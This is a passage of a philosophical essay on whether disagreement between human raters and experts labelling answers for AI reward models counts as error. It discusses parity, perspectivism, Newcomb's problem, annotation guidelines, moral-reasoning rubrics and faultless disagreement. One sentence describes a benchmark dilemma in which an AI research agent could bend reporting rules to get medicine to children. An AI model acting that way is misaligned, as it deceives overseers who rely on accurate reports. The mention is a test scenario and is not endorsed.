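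Schoenfield concedes that the person has no reason to think so that is independent of her standards. Schoenfield adds that defenders of uniqueness are no better off, since they can't give an independent reason for thinking their own standards are the only rational ones. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that the appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem.

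Even if the reply succeeds, it helps raters more than developers. Schoenfield allows that the pill and the evidence may look equally good from a neutral standpoint. A developer choosing between the labels of two equally rational raters is close to that standpoint. Each rater's trust in his or her own standards gives the developer no reason to prefer either label, so the developer must use other evidence, such as a record of accuracy, or keep both labels.

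Schoenfield also applies her position to people who learn where their views came from. In one of her examples, a logic teacher tosses a coin to decide whether to drug a student's coffee, and the drug makes nearly everyone get logic problems wrong. The student should lose confidence in her answer. In another, a woman raised in a religious community learns that she would have become an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere with the same evidence. Schoenfield thinks she may keep her belief if both upbringings would have given her rational standards. By the same reasoning, if an expert learns that another graduate school would have taught her to judge business proposals differently, she has reason for doubt only if her own training might have taught her to reason badly.

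### Options on a par

Many raters compare answers without judging whether either is true. Permissivism about belief doesn't directly cover these comparisons, but a related idea about value does. Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par".

Suppose a rater compares two answers about a carbon tax. Answer A gives a rigorous argument for a narrow conclusion, while answer B reaches a more important conclusion through an argument with a gap. After thinking hard, the rater finds neither better. Someone then corrects a small slip in A, producing A+, which is clearly better than A. If A and B had been exactly equal, A+ would also be better than B. But the rater may still find neither A+ nor B better, in which case A and B weren't equal.

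The rater might not know which of A and B is better, or might be unable to compare them at all. Chang rejects both explanations for the cases that interest her. Her case for comparability begins with a clearly worse argument of B's kind, which everyone can compare with A. If it is improved a little at a time until it is as good as B, no single improvement seems enough to make it incomparable with A, so A and B must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. He argues that "comparable" is vague in the way that "heap" is, and that Chang's reasoning relies on this vagueness.

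Whether two arguments are on a par or incomparable matters less when a rater must choose one. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) describes as "roughly right" the view that a person may rationally choose either of two options on a par. If the arguments are incomparable, neither is better, so the rater hasn't missed a better one. On either account, a rater who chose B when experts chose A did not make an error. This holds only when the arguments really are on a par or incomparable, and a rater who picked B after overlooking the gap still made a mistake.

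Reward models cannot represent parity because they give each answer a single number. Chang notes that, in theories that measure value this way, one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, while 90% prefer A+ to A. The first two results require all three answers to have the same score, which contradicts the third. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts that A+ beats A 76% of the time, A+ beats B 64% of the time and B beats A 64% of the time. The reward model would therefore learn a preference in the two comparisons where raters were evenly split. Letting raters record a tie wouldn't help if the reward model treated ties as equal scores.

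Developers could look for parity by slightly improving the answer a rater didn't choose and asking the same rater to choose again. A rater who switches probably thought the two answers were nearly equal. A rater who doesn't switch may think they are on a par, but may also firmly prefer the original choice or may not have noticed the improvement. Asking the rater to compare the old and new versions directly would test whether they noticed it.

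### Disagreement as data

Researchers who build labelled datasets have reached a similar view through practice. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie* argues against seven "myths" about human annotation, including that every example has one correct label, that disagreement is bad and that experts label better than other people. Their method, CrowdTruth, gives each example to many people and keeps the spread of their labels. Suppose 15 people mark whether a sentence states that a drug treats an illness. Fourteen say yes to "aspirin relieves headaches", and eight say yes to "patients who took aspirin for headaches reported nausea". A majority vote would label both sentences "yes", but the full counts show that the second is a much less clear example.

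Federico Cabitza, Valerio Basile and colleagues defend a broader programme called perspectivism. In its stronger form, researchers keep individual labels throughout training and testing instead of merging them into one answer key. This makes most sense for questions such as whether a joke is offensive, where the answer may depend on who hears it. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues applied similar ideas to language models in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They describe models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular outlook, and models whose answers match the distribution of views in a population.

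These proposals rely on the claim that disagreement carries information, but the evidence for that claim doesn't show that every label is valid. Disagreement can reveal an unclear sentence, a badly worded question, a difference in values or a common mistake. CrowdTruth itself uses patterns of disagreement to find careless workers, which would make no sense if every label were valid. In the Linda problem, a model that matched the distribution of students' answers would choose "feminist bank teller" 85% of the time. That would help predict a survey but mislead anyone who wanted to know which statement is more probable. To learn what a disagreement reveals, researchers need raters' reasons, which the VariErr study collected along with the labels.

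### Counting acceptable answers in Malaysia

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to show that votes conceal valid answers. They identified recurring topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as language, religion and work. A language model then wrote questions about these topics, and three language models each answered every question. Twenty Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept any number of the three responses and were told there was "no single correct answer". Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 questions, producing 963 ratings.

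On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were each accepted by a majority of participants (two or more). Chua and colleagues argue that a system trained towards a single winner would discard the others, even though they may be valid within some cultural, historical or practical frame. They call this loss "preference-validity compression". In practice, a reward model also scores the other responses, but a language model trained on those scores may still almost never produce them.

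The 79% figure is weaker evidence for distinct frames than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 64.9%. Imagine raters who have no frames at all and accept any response with that probability, independently of everything else. The chance that at least two of three accept a given response is

3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ ≈ 0.717

Repeating the calculation with 0.717 gives about an 80% chance that at least two of the three responses win a majority. The table compares the study's results with what these imaginary raters would produce. The right-hand column is calculated from the paper's totals and does not appear in the paper itself.

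| Result | Study | Independent raters with one acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Prompts with exactly one | 19.6% | 17.2% |
| Prompts with none | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted responses | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Times a participant accepted more than one response to a prompt | 70.1% | 71.7% |

People with different frames could produce the same totals as people with none, so the totals can't show whether the participants had frames. A pattern in who accepts what would be better evidence of frames. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians with such a pattern. Nationally, respondents were almost evenly split over whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera, the Malays and indigenous peoples, but 73% of Malay respondents supported them, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia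 preferred equal treatment. Three randomly assigned raters per prompt are too few to reveal such a pattern within a prompt.

Another of the study's results, response A's lead under the single-winner rule, may come almost entirely from how ties were broken. A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that picking winners distorts the results. But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, and Chua and colleagues do not state how they broke ties. If ties went to the earliest letter, independent raters who accepted each response at its actual overall rate would be expected to give A about 58 wins, B 35 and C 14.

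Chua and colleagues considered whether some participants simply accepted everything. They found almost no correlation (−0.09) between how many responses a participant accepted and how often that participant's choices agreed with the majority. With only 20 participants, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. Participants who accepted everything could also agree with the majority often, since most responses had majority support. The researchers wanted one response that agreed with the view in the prompt, one that disagreed and one that balanced the two, but on sensitive topics the models often gave more cautious answers. Some responses were therefore similar, and accepting two similar responses doesn't mean endorsing two different views.

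The paper's opening example has a different problem, underspecification. "When did Malaysia become independent?" could mean "When did the Federation of Malaya become independent?" (1957) or "When did Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore form Malaysia?" (1963). Chua and colleagues treat both dates as valid under different frames, but these are two questions, each with one correct answer. A good reply would give both dates and explain them, and a rater who knew the history could accept that reply whichever frame he or she preferred.

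The written reasons are more informative than the totals. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, two participants accepted a response that the single-winner rule would discard. The reason given was that it balanced moral principle with career obligations and offered realistic options. On a prompt about a village proverb, participants accepted a response because it interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. People who give reasons like these have evidently read the responses and thought about them.

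Chua and colleagues present four such examples, which they call illustrative. In all four, every participant accepted the winning response, including those who also accepted a discarded one. The examples therefore show individuals who found more than one answer acceptable, rather than people whose frames led them to opposite verdicts. In the case closest to a conflict, one participant rejected a response that the other two accepted, but the published examples explain only the acceptances. If that participant rejected the reading of the proverb because the proverb really is an insult in the village, the disagreement is about what the proverb means, and someone who knows the local usage could say who is right.

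## The view that an answer is right or wrong only by a stated standard

Two people can disagree about whether to take a medical test and still agree on what a given rule recommends. For every 1,000 people, the screening test described earlier finds nine who are ill and gives about 89 false alarms. Suppose the rule is that missing a case is as bad as 20 false alarms. Finding nine cases then makes up for 180, more than the test causes, so by this rule people should take the test. If missing a case is only as bad as five false alarms, finding nine cases makes up for only 45, so people should not take it. The recommendation changes when a missed case is about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Perhaps no fact determines whether the right figure is 5 or 20, but anyone can check which recommendation follows from each.

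Some people think that in most disputed reasoning tasks, an answer is right or wrong only by a stated standard, meaning an explicit rule, theory or rubric that raters have to apply. On this view, there are facts about what each theory or value implies, even if there is no fact about which is best, so normative ground truth exists once someone fixes the standard. A rater's divergence from experts is an error only if the developers asked the rater to apply that standard and the label conflicts with it. For example, a rater might advise against the screening test because she considers a missed case as bad as five false alarms. She has made no error unless the instructions told her to treat it as being as bad as 20.

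The main attraction of this view is that developers can check labels without settling questions that experts have argued about for decades. It is also fair to raters, because they are judged only by rules they were given.

### What each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem

Decision theory has an unusually clear example in a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A person can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor has already guessed that the person will take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

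| Choice | The million is in the closed box | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by how likely it is given that the person makes the choice. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it and put the million there, so the expected payoffs are

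One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and the person's choice can't change that. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking only the closed box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, and therefore whatever the prediction was.

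A rater who writes that evidential decision theory recommends two boxes here is mistaken, even if taking two boxes is the wiser choice. The rater may have reasoned that two boxes always contain $1,000 more than one, but that is the causal theorist's argument. Memorising "evidential means one box" can also lead to a wrong answer. If the predictor were right only half the time, one box would be worth $500,000 on average and two boxes $501,000, so the evidential theory would recommend taking both. It recommends one box only when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

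A rater who says that two boxes is the right choice is instead taking a side in a dispute between theories. People who favour one box point out that those who take it usually leave with a million dollars. People who favour two reply that a friend who could see inside the closed box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. Both sides accept the arithmetic above. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who brought the puzzle to wide attention in 1969, found that the people he asked split almost evenly. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes a passage saying that each half thought the other was "just being silly".

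Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built this distinction into a 2024 dataset of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Their capability questions have a single answer that decision theorists would not dispute, such as what a named theory recommends. Decision theorists disagree on the attitude questions, such as what a person should do. Researchers can score a model's answers to the capability questions, but its answers to the attitude questions show only which theory it tends to follow. The same division would work for raters.

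Philosophers are still split. Of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured one box, 39% favoured two, and 31% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. (Respondents could endorse more than one option.) A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer it. Specialists favoured two boxes by a much wider margin. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to a post titled *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

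If there is a right answer, the specialists' majority is some evidence for taking two boxes, but it comes from 48 people, and sympathy for a theory may affect whether a person specialises in it. Oesterheld and colleagues found that language models with higher scores on the capability questions tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box. Stanovich and West treated the answers of able people as evidence about which norm is correct, but here the able models and the human specialists would support different norms. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, their report on the survey, Bourget and Chalmers decline to offer its results as a guide to which views are true, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

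### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

If an error requires an instruction, the wording of the instruction matters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own views. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one view, which the developers have written in a guideline. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

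The same label can be good data under one method and an error under the other. Suppose a post abuses the supporters of a football club, and a company's guideline defines hate speech as attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion. A rater marks the post as hateful. The label is an accurate report of the rater's view if the question was "Do you personally find this hateful?", but it is wrong if the question was whether the post breaks the guideline, even though the rater's opinion of the post may be the same in both cases.

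Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20, each of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The table shows how often pairs of people agreed. It also shows Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
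|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same request, with only a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The most useful result for people who train reward models comes from the last group, which was asked to apply criteria and given a brief definition. Its members agreed no more than people who were asked for their opinions. A developer who asks for the "better" answer and adds a sentence about accuracy may therefore still be collecting personal views. Detailed guidelines did increase agreement, but the experiment measured only consistency, and raters could reach the same kappa by applying a bad guideline.

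Prescriptive annotation also makes disagreement easier to interpret. When two raters disagree about what a guideline requires, either a rater has misapplied it or the guideline is unclear, and in both cases the developers know they have something to fix. With descriptive labels, a disagreement may reflect a real difference in outlook or a careless mistake. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two methods, because the labels neither represent a range of views nor apply one view consistently.

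Even a prescriptive label often lacks the detail a reviewer needs to check it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes recording it with every label. If the rater who marked the football post as hateful had cited a rule about threats of violence, a reviewer would know to check whether the post contained a threat. A label with no cited rule would probably be a personal view.

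### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that AI systems should aim to meet normative standards suited to their roles, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car, instead of aiming to satisfy raters' preferences.

Developers of language models usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, not which would make the rater's own life better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call replies to such questions "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A teacher makes this kind of judgment when marking one essay above another, even if the teacher enjoyed the weaker essay more. On this view, the rater's choice is therefore evidence about how well each answer meets the standard developers care about.

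They add that preferences would make a poor target even if developers could measure them perfectly, because preferences change with time and setting, and some are unacceptable. In one of their examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The users are right about what they would enjoy, but whether a model should write such stories also depends on the law and the copyright holders' interests. Similarly, if most raters fail to notice a form of abuse that targets a minority, averaging their labels produces a model that fails to detect it.

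Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant as the standard for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and doesn't pretend to know which option is best when the user faces a hard choice. It also respects other people's interests, so it may refuse to help harm them.

This argument supports judging answers by a standard, but it doesn't show that the standard must be written down. People can recognise bad assistance without a rubric, just as they can recognise bad manners. Someone who thinks an answer can be wrong only by a stated standard would reply that two raters may have different ideas of a good assistant. One may value a warning about a risky investment, while the other finds it patronising. On this view, neither rater is wrong until the developers say whether they want such warnings.

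### A rubric for moral reasoning

Researchers have tried to write such standards even for moral dilemmas, where they expect people to disagree about the verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 specialists in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a user asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked for them out of care. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

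The specialists wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might test whether an answer identifies a relevant consideration or explains how two considerations weigh against each other. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for a critically important feature to −3 for a critically detrimental one. A second expert reviewed every rubric, and a language model assessed whether each answer met each criterion. In a sample of cases used to check the model's assessments, two experts agreed well on which criteria an answer had met, with a kappa of 0.75, and the model's labels matched theirs reasonably well but not perfectly.

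The rubrics are supposed to assess reasoning without favouring a conclusion. To test this, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be chance. Thirty dilemmas are too few to exclude a modest bias, but the result suggests that a rubric can assess an argument without prescribing a verdict. A rater could likewise use one to mark an argument as strong while rejecting its conclusion.

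Chiu and colleagues then scored the reasoning that 14 language models from 2025 wrote before giving their final answers. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, but the individual results in its table average 47.9%.)

A smaller set of 150 dilemmas resembles the capability questions about Newcomb's problem. For each dilemma, the researchers told the models which of five moral theories to use, and the experts wrote criteria for reasoning within that theory. A model can therefore fail to reason as the theory requires whether or not the theory is right. The models averaged 65.9% on Kant's theory of duty and 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges an act by the happiness it produces. They averaged less on Aristotle's ethics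 of character (58.0%) and on David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain between self-interested people (56.7%).

Anyone can reproduce the $990,000 in Newcomb's problem, but working out what Kant's theory requires of a particular person takes judgment, and the rubric's writers may get it wrong. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examined the 11,450 criteria for the 500 dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues had made public. The specialists had been instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, rather than ones tied to a particular line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had one language model find and rewrite criteria that broke this requirement, and had another review the changes. They changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. When they rescored 13 models' existing answers, the average rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

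If the language models judged the criteria correctly, many answers had lost marks because of faults in the answer key. The rise in scores is not strong evidence of this by itself, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy, so scores would have risen even if the original criteria had been reasonable. After the rewrite, all 13 models scored between 84.2 and 91.8, and the small Gemma 3 4B outscored the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. Perhaps small models are good at this task, or perhaps the new criteria are so easy to satisfy that they don't separate good answers from mediocre ones.

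Another of Zhu and Lazar's results is more persuasive. They paired the specialists' criteria with language models' criteria that made the same or a closely related point, and applied both to the same answers. The answers met 81.4% of the specialists' criteria and 89.4% of the models'. The specialists often added a word such as "honestly" or combined two demands in one criterion, so an answer could make the moral point and still fail the criterion. A rater who thought such an answer had made the point would have disagreed with the experts because of how they worded the criterion.

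### Who chooses the standard

A standard can be wrong, and raters who follow it carefully will then reproduce its mistakes. Suppose raters work from a guideline that favors gambling advice treating a run of reds as a reason to bet on black. A rater who follows it makes no error by the stated standard, but the reward model learns a falsehood about roulette. Defenders of the view can blame whoever wrote the guideline, but to do so they have to appeal to a truth about roulette that holds whether or not any standard includes it.

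A more basic version of the same difficulty arises in logic. In a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts the premises of Achilles' argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows from the others. When Achilles adds it, the tortoise demands another premise linking the enlarged set to the conclusion, and so on without end. If every inference needed a stated rule, nobody could infer anything. Even the claim that evidential decision theory favours one box relies on arithmetic that is correct whether or not the instructions mention it.

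A narrower form of the view is more plausible. Logic, arithmetic and probability would apply to every reasoning task by default, and developers would need to state a standard only where competing theories or values give different answers. The students who bet on "feminist bank teller" would then be wrong even without a stated rubric, but the rater who takes both of Newcomb's boxes would not be. People would still argue about what the defaults should include. Many economists would include expected-utility theory, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational person need not follow it.

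Someone still has to choose between theories and values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should negotiate its standards. They expect people to agree on norms for a particular role more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. Where people can't agree and a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could use its own standards. Where a system could do serious harm to others, they hope the parties would at least agree on minimum safety rules. Röttger and colleagues make the more modest point that outsiders can read written guidelines and object to them, which isn't possible when a standard exists only in the habits of 40 contractors.

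If patients, doctors and insurers negotiate a rubric and agree that a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, that is a good reason to use the figure, because it reflects what they care about. But their agreement could not make it true that a positive test means a 90% chance of disease. So negotiation can settle which values a rubric applies to a clinical question, but the rubric's factual claims need the same evidence as any other factual claim.

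### When the standard runs out

Even a well-chosen standard may not settle how to apply it. Lawyers have argued about this for decades, most famously in the dispute between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin. In Hart's example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought general words always have borderline cases like these, in which a judge has to use discretion. In a passage that Oxford Law Blogs (2024) quotes, he denies that such cases have "one uniquely correct answer to be found" and describes a good decision as a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests.

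Dworkin replied that law contains principles as well as rules, and that principles still guide a judge when the rules don't settle a case. His best-known example is an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather, who had left him property in his will. The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism*, Dworkin held that interpreters work out people's rights by identifying the principles behind legal practice. On this view, a judge who overlooks the relevant principle can give the wrong answer in a hard case, even if no statute addresses it.

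Principles seem to help more in some cases than in others. The principle about profiting from wrongdoing bears directly on a murderer's inheritance, but it is hard to name one that decides whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, raises this mismatch as a difficulty for the debate. Ryu and Sewell (2025), in *The Hart-Dworkin Debate*, describe another challenge to Hart, which is that officials disagree about why certain facts make a claim about the law true. One judge may think that only a statute's wording counts, while another thinks its purpose counts. Philosophers have not settled what law is. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% of the 618 who answered favoured legal positivism, Hart's general position, and 45% rejected it, although a positivist need not accept everything Hart wrote about discretion.

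Written rules for AI systems produce the same disputes. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the rule "minimize harm". One reader may take it to cover only physical injury, while another includes damage to feelings or reputation. Suppose two raters compare a blunt answer about a user's failing business with a gentler one and choose differently because they read "harm" differently. If Hart is right, and nothing else in the instructions settles the meaning, neither rater has made an error, because the task is underspecified. If Dworkin's approach applies to guidelines, the raters should ask which reading best fits the purpose of the whole document, and one of them may have got it wrong.

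Whether that rater is at fault depends on whether the standard includes unstated principles. If it does, it is never completely stated, and raters can be wrong about something the developers didn't write. That would bring the view closer to the belief in right answers that it was meant to avoid. Its defenders do better to follow Hart and say that the standard gives no answer in unclear cases. They lose little if most cases are clear, since doubt about whether a bicycle is a vehicle doesn't make it doubtful that a lorry is one.

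Developers can also rewrite a rule before anyone relies on it, which a judge deciding a case usually can't do. A study by He and colleagues tested this on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. They revised ambiguous rules, much as a government agency clarifies a statute, and separately told interpreters which method of reading to use, much as courts follow established rules of interpretation. Both changes made a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent. But a consistent panel may still share a misreading, and sooner or later a case will arise that the developers didn't foresee when they revised the rule. Even specialists don't always agree when they have detailed criteria. The psychiatrists who judged the safety of mental-health chatbots, for example, disagreed despite sharing a rubric.

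## Must one party to a disagreement be at fault?

The three views first differ on whether a disagreement between a rater and an expert means that at least one of them is at fault. Crispin Wright has worked for about three decades on a test to identify the subjects where this is true. He has also had to deal with a short proof that seems to show it is true in every subject.

### A restaurant bill and a plate of rhubarb

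Suppose two people agree to leave a 12% tip but disagree about how much that is. Wright (2021) points out in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* that at least one of them must have made an arithmetic mistake, pressed a wrong key or used a faulty phone. We can know this without seeing the bill. In the earlier *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, Wright (2006) imagines that the philosopher Timothy Williamson finds stewed rhubarb delicious while he himself dislikes its dry acidity. Each rejects what the other accepts, but most people would say that neither is wrong and that they should agree to differ.

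Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, separates the two kinds of dispute by comparing forming a belief to taking a photograph or pressing a key into wax. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, a camera was faulty or someone misused it. If two wax impressions of the same key don't match, the wax was poor or someone made an impression badly. Likewise, if people who study a subject are recording facts that exist independently of them, then when their beliefs conflict, at least one of them must be at fault.

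A subject has cognitive command if people can know a priori, without investigating the particular dispute, that any difference of opinion about it involves a cognitive shortcoming. Wright exempts differences due to three kinds of vagueness:

- The disputed statement may be vague. Two raters can disagree about whether a 300-word answer is "long".
- The standards for accepting it may be vague. It may be unclear whether two small studies are enough to call a claim "well supported".
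- People may require different amounts of evidence before they believe something.

The last exemption applies to Maya and Tom, because they were equally confident that a drug worked but set different thresholds for accepting the claim. Their different labels therefore don't show that either reasoned badly, or that drug trials are a matter of taste.

*Truth Wronged* (Rumfitt, 1995), a review of the book in which Wright introduced the test, gives ignorance, inattention and prejudice as examples of shortcomings. Wright also counts relying on bad evidence, misjudging good evidence, and trusting defective senses or an unreliable memory. Disliking rhubarb is not a shortcoming, nor is caring more about false alarms than other people do.

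A subject has cognitive command only if any disagreement about it must involve a mistake, and it isn't enough that every disagreement so far has. If all the raters who ever disagreed about a joke had misheard it, humour still wouldn't have cognitive command, because the next two raters might hear the joke perfectly and still disagree. Where a subject does have cognitive command, a disagreement between a rater and an expert shows that at least one of them has made a mistake, but not which one.

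### A proof that someone is always mistaken

In a faultless disagreement, one person believes a claim, such as "rhubarb is delicious", another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In *Faultless disagreement* (2004), Kölbel writes that most people have a healthy intuition that such disagreements exist. But a short argument, which Wright calls the Simple Deduction, seems to rule them out.

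1. A accepts p.
2. B rejects p.
3. Suppose neither of them is mistaken.
4. If p were true, B would be mistaken. By line 3 B is not mistaken, so p is not true.
5. But if p is not true, A is mistaken, which contradicts line 3.

The first three lines therefore can't all be true. The argument doesn't assume that p must be either true or false, and it applies to any claim that one person can accept and another reject. If it shows that someone must have fallen short in every disagreement, then claims about desserts have cognitive command just as claims about sums do, and the test can't distinguish matters of taste from matters of fact.

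Wright thinks that the argument, read this way, proves too much, because it would apply equally to a shade on the border between red and purple. Two people with normal sight may describe the shade differently, and both descriptions seem permissible. If one of them must be wrong, red must end at an exact point, even though nobody can find it. Williamson accepts this, since he believes that vague words have sharp boundaries that people can't detect. Someone could likewise hold that rhubarb either is or isn't delicious, whether or not anyone can find out. Wright calls this position "rampant realism". It is consistent, but it requires deliciousness to be a property that competent speakers can be completely wrong about when they judge an ordinary pudding.

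The two people might be faultless in a weaker sense, where one holds a false belief but neither was careless. This is possible when neither could have found out the truth. It is less plausible for food, because it is hard to see how something could be delicious if nobody could tell. If rhubarb is delicious, then B could have known it but didn't. Wright uses this principle in one version of the proof to conclude that someone's method was faulty as well as their belief.

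### Which step to reject

Contextualists deny that A and B disagree about a single claim. They think "rhubarb is delicious" means something like "rhubarb is delicious by my standards", so both people can be right. Wright objects that this isn't how people use the word. Someone who calls rhubarb delicious and finds that nobody else at the table likes it will often retreat to "well, I like it", which wouldn't be a retreat if that were all the speaker had meant. On a rating form, however, developers can make the contextualist reading correct by asking "Which answer do you prefer?" Two raters who choose differently are then each reporting their own preference, so they don't contradict each other. Raters who give different answers to "Which answer is clearer?" may be contradicting each other.

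Relativists accept that A and B are judging the same claim, but reject the inference in line 4 from "p is true" to "B is mistaken". Kölbel holds that truth in such matters is relative to a perspective, and the philosopher John MacFarlane holds that it is relative to the situation of whoever is assessing the claim. If p is true relative to A's tastes and false relative to B's, B may have made no mistake by the tastes that matter for B's judgment.

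Wright argues that relativism fails whichever person's tastes determine whether an opinion is true. If the assessor's tastes do, A must count B's opinion as false and B must count A's as false, so each still thinks the other is mistaken. If the tastes of the person who made the judgment do, both opinions are true, but the two people no longer disagree, just as someone in New York who calls the weather stifling doesn't disagree with someone in Scotland who calls it cool. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* adds that learning of a faultless disagreement of this kind would never rationally require either party to change their mind. That seems acceptable for tastes in rhubarb, but it is a serious problem for judgments of arguments, because learning that a careful reader disagrees is often a good reason to check the reasoning again.

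Wright's answer has changed. In 2006 he accepted all five lines but rejected a further step that people take without noticing. The proof shows that A and B can't both be free of mistakes. The further step is to conclude that A is mistaken or B is, which classical logic allows. Intuitionists, who developed a different logic for mathematics, don't allow this step in general. They hold that a mathematical claim is true only if someone could in principle prove it. Nobody knows whether anyone could prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so intuitionists decline to assert that it is either true or false. Wright argued that people should be equally cautious about taste, because nothing guarantees that every dispute about it has an answer someone could know. An observer then has no reason to insist that one of the rhubarb eaters in particular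 is wrong.

But the observer can't say that nobody is wrong, because the proof rules that out. Wright regarded this as a weakness and ended the essay by sketching a form of relativism, which he later gave up because it implied that the two parties no longer disagree. He also came to think that the intuitionist answer was inadequate for the disputants themselves. An observer may be able to avoid calling either of them mistaken, but each disputant, just by having an opinion, is committed to calling the other mistaken.

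His 2021 answer is that "mistaken" need not imply a fault. When someone calls a sum false, they mean that it misrepresents something. When Williamson calls Wright's opinion of rhubarb false, he only records that he disagrees, so he can consistently think the opinion is as good as his own. Wright still expects people to withdraw a claim about taste in some circumstances and say only "I enjoy it" or "I laughed":

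- Their reaction changes from one occasion to the next for no clear reason.
- Hardly anyone else shares it.
- Something more important overrides it. An audience laughed when the comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain, until they realised that he was seriously ill.
- Something has distorted it, such as the taste of toothpaste.

A disagreement about taste is faultless only if none of these conditions requires either person to withdraw their judgment. This version is useful for thinking about raters because it lets us fault some judgments of taste without inventing hidden facts about what is delicious. But it assumes that judgments of taste have no further standard of correctness, which realists deny. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used such disputes as evidence both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism, so the feeling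 that nobody is wrong about rhubarb is unlikely to decide between these views.

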